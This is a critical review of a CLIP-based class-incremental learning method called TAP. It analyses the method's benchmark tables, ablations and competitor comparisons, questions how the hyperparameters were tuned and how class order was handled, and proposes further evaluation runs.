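| CUB-200 (birds) | 63.72 | 77.68 | 81.53 | 82.76 |
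| UCF-101 (human actions) | 67.79 | 85.79 | 98.07 | 98.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.38 | 76.63 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 72.14 | 75.60 | 80.41 | 81.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.32 | 74.55 | 80.83 | 83.05 |
| Cars | 78.51 | 87.35 | 90.77 | 91.31 |
| Food-101 | 85.46 | 85.50 | 89.06 | 89.73 |

The first column shows how much of each vocabulary CLIP could already name before session 1. On Food-101, CLIP correctly named 85.46% of the test images, and class means built from the labelled training photographs reached 85.50%. The photographs therefore added almost nothing in that form, while TAP gained about four points. A "new" dish on Food-101 is only one the run had not yet covered, and the score mostly reflects pretraining.

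Aircraft is the opposite case. Names alone gave 18.48%, but class means on the same frozen features gave 47.94%, so the features separated many aircraft models that CLIP could not match to their names. Most of TAP's 46-point gain probably comes from connecting names to distinctions already in the features. The gain is not evidence that the encoder had never processed photographs of these aircraft, because only an overlap test could show that.

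Averaging over the nine datasets obscures this variety. TAP gained 18 points over zero-shot CLIP on average, but nearly half of the total gain came from Aircraft and UCF-101. The UCF-101 score is worth checking separately because its images come from video clips, many of them cut from the same original video, so near-identical frames could be in both the training and the test set.

Wang and colleagues report that TAP's average final accuracy over nine datasets is 2.93 points higher than that of HASTEN, the competitor with the best average. Compared with the best competitor on each dataset, TAP leads by an average of 1.55 points, ranging from 0.45 on UCF-101 to 3.87 on Aircraft. Its lead on all nine datasets is better evidence of an advantage than any one of these margins, provided that nobody tuned TAP more carefully than its competitors.

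### Why the division changes the average

ImageNet-R has 200 concepts, and the table gives its results under both divisions in per cent.

| Method | Final, equal sessions | Final, half first | Average, equal sessions | Average, half first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 77.32 | 77.32 | 83.50 | 79.72 |
| Class means | 74.55 | 74.55 | 81.13 | 76.92 |
| TAP | 83.05 | 83.27 | 88.06 | 85.21 |

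Class means reach the same final accuracy however the vocabulary is divided. Their average accuracy differs between the two divisions because it covers different tests. Equal sessions of 20 concepts give ten tests, with 20 to 200 names to choose from, while the other division gives six tests, starting at 100 names.

Wang and colleagues fixed the class order, so the last six tests of the first run should be identical to the six tests of the second. Given the published figures, the first run's four extra tests, with 20 to 80 names, must have averaged about 87.4%. Those four easy tests account for the entire 4.2-point difference between the two runs' averages. Zero-shot CLIP learns nothing in either run, but its average is also 3.8 points lower in the second run for the same reason.

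TAP's final accuracy differs by 0.22 points between the two runs. Its photograph statistics end up the same in both, so the difference probably comes from the template weights, which TAP trains against whichever names have arrived so far. The difference is at most 0.26 points on any of the nine datasets.

### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ImageNet-R with equal sessions.

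| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate covariance for each concept | 78.66 | 71.15 |
| Blended with the shared covariance | 86.58 | 81.27 |
| Combined with the text prediction | 87.92 | 82.88 |
| With learned template weights | 88.06 | 83.05 |

The shared covariance adds 7.9 points to the average and ten points to the final score. ImageNet-R has only about 120 training images per concept, too few to estimate a reliable 512 × 512 covariance matrix for each one. Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FeCAM*, found the same weakness with a different encoder on CIFAR-100. Separate matrices without stabilisation gave 14.6% final accuracy, compared with 51.6% for class means. They reached 62.1% only after shrinkage and two kinds of rescaling.

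The shared covariance alone provides most of the classifier's accuracy, though the order of the table makes it look like an addition to the separate ones. With α = 0, the classifier is Hayes and Kanan's shared-covariance method, which averaged 85.19%. Blending in a tenth of each concept's own covariance added 1.4 points. Without that blending, the method was still ahead of BOFA (84.82%) and RAPF (84.56%), which both adapt CLIP during the run, and about a point behind ENGINE (86.23%), the best of the other methods. Wang and colleagues did not include the shared-covariance method in their main comparison.

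The text prediction adds 1.3 points. At the last test it corrected 3.10% of the images and introduced errors on 1.32%. The learned template weights add 0.14 points to the average score and 0.17 to the final score. The published scores are all consistent with a test set of 6,000 images, so the final gain amounts to ten more images classified correctly. Without learning these weights, TAP would need no gradient training, and its final accuracy would not depend on the order of the concepts.

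TAP is also fast. On the same graphics card, all ten ImageNet-R sessions took 161 seconds, against 1,729 for BOFA and 2,410 for ENGINE. Classifying one test image took 3.15 milliseconds, against 5.92 and 39.37. BOFA and ENGINE both adapt CLIP by gradient descent during the run, so the comparison shows the speed benefit of avoiding it. The comparison does not include times for class means or FeCAM, which also keep the encoder frozen and are the natural methods to compare with TAP on speed.

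### Checking the competing scores

All the competing scores come from Wang and colleagues' own runs, and they mostly seem to have run the CLIP-based methods well. *BOFA* (2025) reports 59.67% final accuracy on Aircraft for its method, and the re-run gave 60.76%. *External Knowledge Injection for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 58.69% for its method, ENGINE, and the re-run gave 58.66%. For RAPF on ImageNet-R, however, Zhou and colleagues measured 70.48%, while Wang and colleagues obtained 79.78%.

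Results for methods that store old images vary much more between papers. MEMO, with 20 stored images per concept, finished at 25.41% on Aircraft in Zhou and colleagues' comparison and at 63.43% in the new one. TAP leads MEMO by 39 points using the first figure and by 1.2 points using the second.

Food-101 scores are not comparable between the two papers. Zero-shot CLIP scored 81.92% in the 2025 paper and 85.46% in the TAP paper, and class means also scored almost four points higher in the TAP paper. On CIFAR-100, both baselines match to two decimals, so the CLIP weights are probably the same. Zero-shot CLIP uses no training images and class means use no class names, so a difference in only one of these would not explain both gaps. This suggests that the Food-101 test images differ.

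The SRDA scores are harder to accept. SRDA uses the same blend of covariances as TAP, yet it finished ImageNet-R at 64.47%, while the photograph part of TAP reached 81.27%. On Cars, SRDA ended at 80.01% with equal sessions and 87.79% with half the concepts first, though a classifier built from class statistics should reach nearly the same accuracy either way. The likely cause is the settings or the update rule in the re-run, so the comparison is little evidence of whether TAP improves on SRDA.

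The comparison omits ridge regression, although Wang and colleagues discuss it. Hu and colleagues ran two ridge methods, ACIL and RanPAC, with CLIP on four of the nine datasets, and their class-means scores are within half a point of those in the TAP paper. TAP's final accuracy exceeds the better of the two by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, 1.0 on UCF-101, 1.3 on Cars and 4.4 on Aircraft. On ImageNet-R, Zhou and colleagues measured 79.68% for RanPAC, 3.4 points below TAP. TAP would probably still rank first if ridge regression were included, but on some datasets its lead would be much smaller than its lead over the methods that train.

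### What the paper leaves open

Every run uses a single class order, from random seed 1993. The order has little effect on TAP's final accuracy, which can depend on it only through the template weights, but it does affect TAP's average accuracy and the results of the methods that train. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning*, ran the same benchmark with five orders. On Aircraft, class means finished at 48.09% every time, while their average accuracy was 61.05% with a standard deviation of 1.28 points. Seed 1993 gave an average accuracy of 59.24%, so it is one of the less favourable orders for that dataset. The final accuracy of PACE, their trained method, had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points. TAP's final leads on Cars, Food-101 and UCF-101 are all below 0.7 points, so a different order could plausibly reverse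 one of them.

Wang and colleagues tested 120 combinations of the mixing coefficients α and γ on ImageNet-R and marked the setting they report, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. They do not explain how they chose it, mention any validation images, or say whether they used the same values for the other eight datasets. The average accuracy at the marked setting is 88.06%, the same as in the main table, so the test of combinations used the same images as the final score.

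Tuning can hardly explain the result on ImageNet-R. Moving α to 0.05 or 0.2, or γ to 0.4 or 0.6, lowers average accuracy by at most 0.23 points, while TAP leads by 1.8. On Cars, TAP leads by only 0.18 points, so a small advantage from tuning could produce the lead. The α of 0.55 on ImageNet, where each concept has about ten times as many images, suggests that the best α also depends on the data.

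The value of λ may matter as much, but it isn't in the paper's text. TAP scales every feature to length 1, so the variances in all 512 directions add up to less than 1 and average less than 0.002. A λ of 0.01 would be more than five times that average, and the classifier would come close to using plain class means.

Cha and Cho (2024) give a general reason for caution in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*. They chose hyperparameters on one dataset and tested them on another with the same session plan. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance. Cha and Cho also list many published studies that tuned directly on test data.

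The paper reports only accuracy over all taught concepts together, with no forgetting measure and no separate scores for old and new concepts. TAP's photograph part matches a joint classifier by construction, so almost none of its losses in the three-part division can come from sequential training. This is less certain for the text part, because TAP fits each new concept's template weights only on images of new concepts. That could slightly favour new names, and a pooled score would not show it.

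The list also has no tests with untaught names. TAP's photograph part has no mean for an untaught concept, so the combined formula cannot score one. *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports accuracy on taught concepts, accuracy on untaught concepts, and the harmonic mean of the two. Reporting all three is better practice for a system built on CLIP.

**Storage.** TAP stores one matrix of about 1 MB per concept, which comes to about 210 MB for ImageNet-R's 200 concepts and 315 MB for the 300 scenes of SUN-397. The paper reports peak graphics memory during training, but not these totals. The features of all 24,000 ImageNet-R training images would take only 49 MB, so the matrices do not save space here.

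### The runs that would settle it

Most of these runs are cheap, because the features stay the same and a tester can store them once.

1. **Fix the settings elsewhere.** Choose α, γ, λ and the two softmax temperatures on a separate group of concepts or on another dataset with the same session plan, then run all nine datasets once with those values. Tune SRDA in the same way. If TAP's lead over it shrinks to a point or two, most of the gain comes from the blend, which Friedman proposed in 1989.
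2. **Add the missing frozen baselines.** Run the shared covariance alone, ACIL and RanPAC on all nine datasets, with the same features and test images.
3. **Repeat with more orders.** Use six to ten random orders plus an easy and a hard one, and compare TAP with ENGINE, BOFA and HASTEN order by order.
4. **Publish the full table of accuracies.** Report each session's concepts after every later session, with class means beside them, and give old and new concepts separate scores. Run it once with equal template weights, to show whether the learned ones favour new names.
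5. **Train a joint reference.** *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* gives 61.12% on Aircraft and 82.35% on CIFAR-100 for joint training of its CLIP model. TAP scores higher on both, so that figure cannot serve as a ceiling. A carefully tuned joint run of the whole encoder would show what freezing costs.
6. **Measure accuracy against storage.** Compare the full matrices with one shared matrix and with variances only. In Goswami and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, keeping only the variances lowered final accuracy from 62.1% to 55.2%, but it reduced each concept's matrix to 512 numbers.
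7. **Use concepts newer than the encoder.** *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* also introduces TV100, which contains images from 100 television series released after 2021. Zero-shot CLIP scores about 10% on it, partly because the researchers kept the series that CLIP found hardest. A large gain for TAP on TV100 would be stronger evidence of learning than any score on Food-101.
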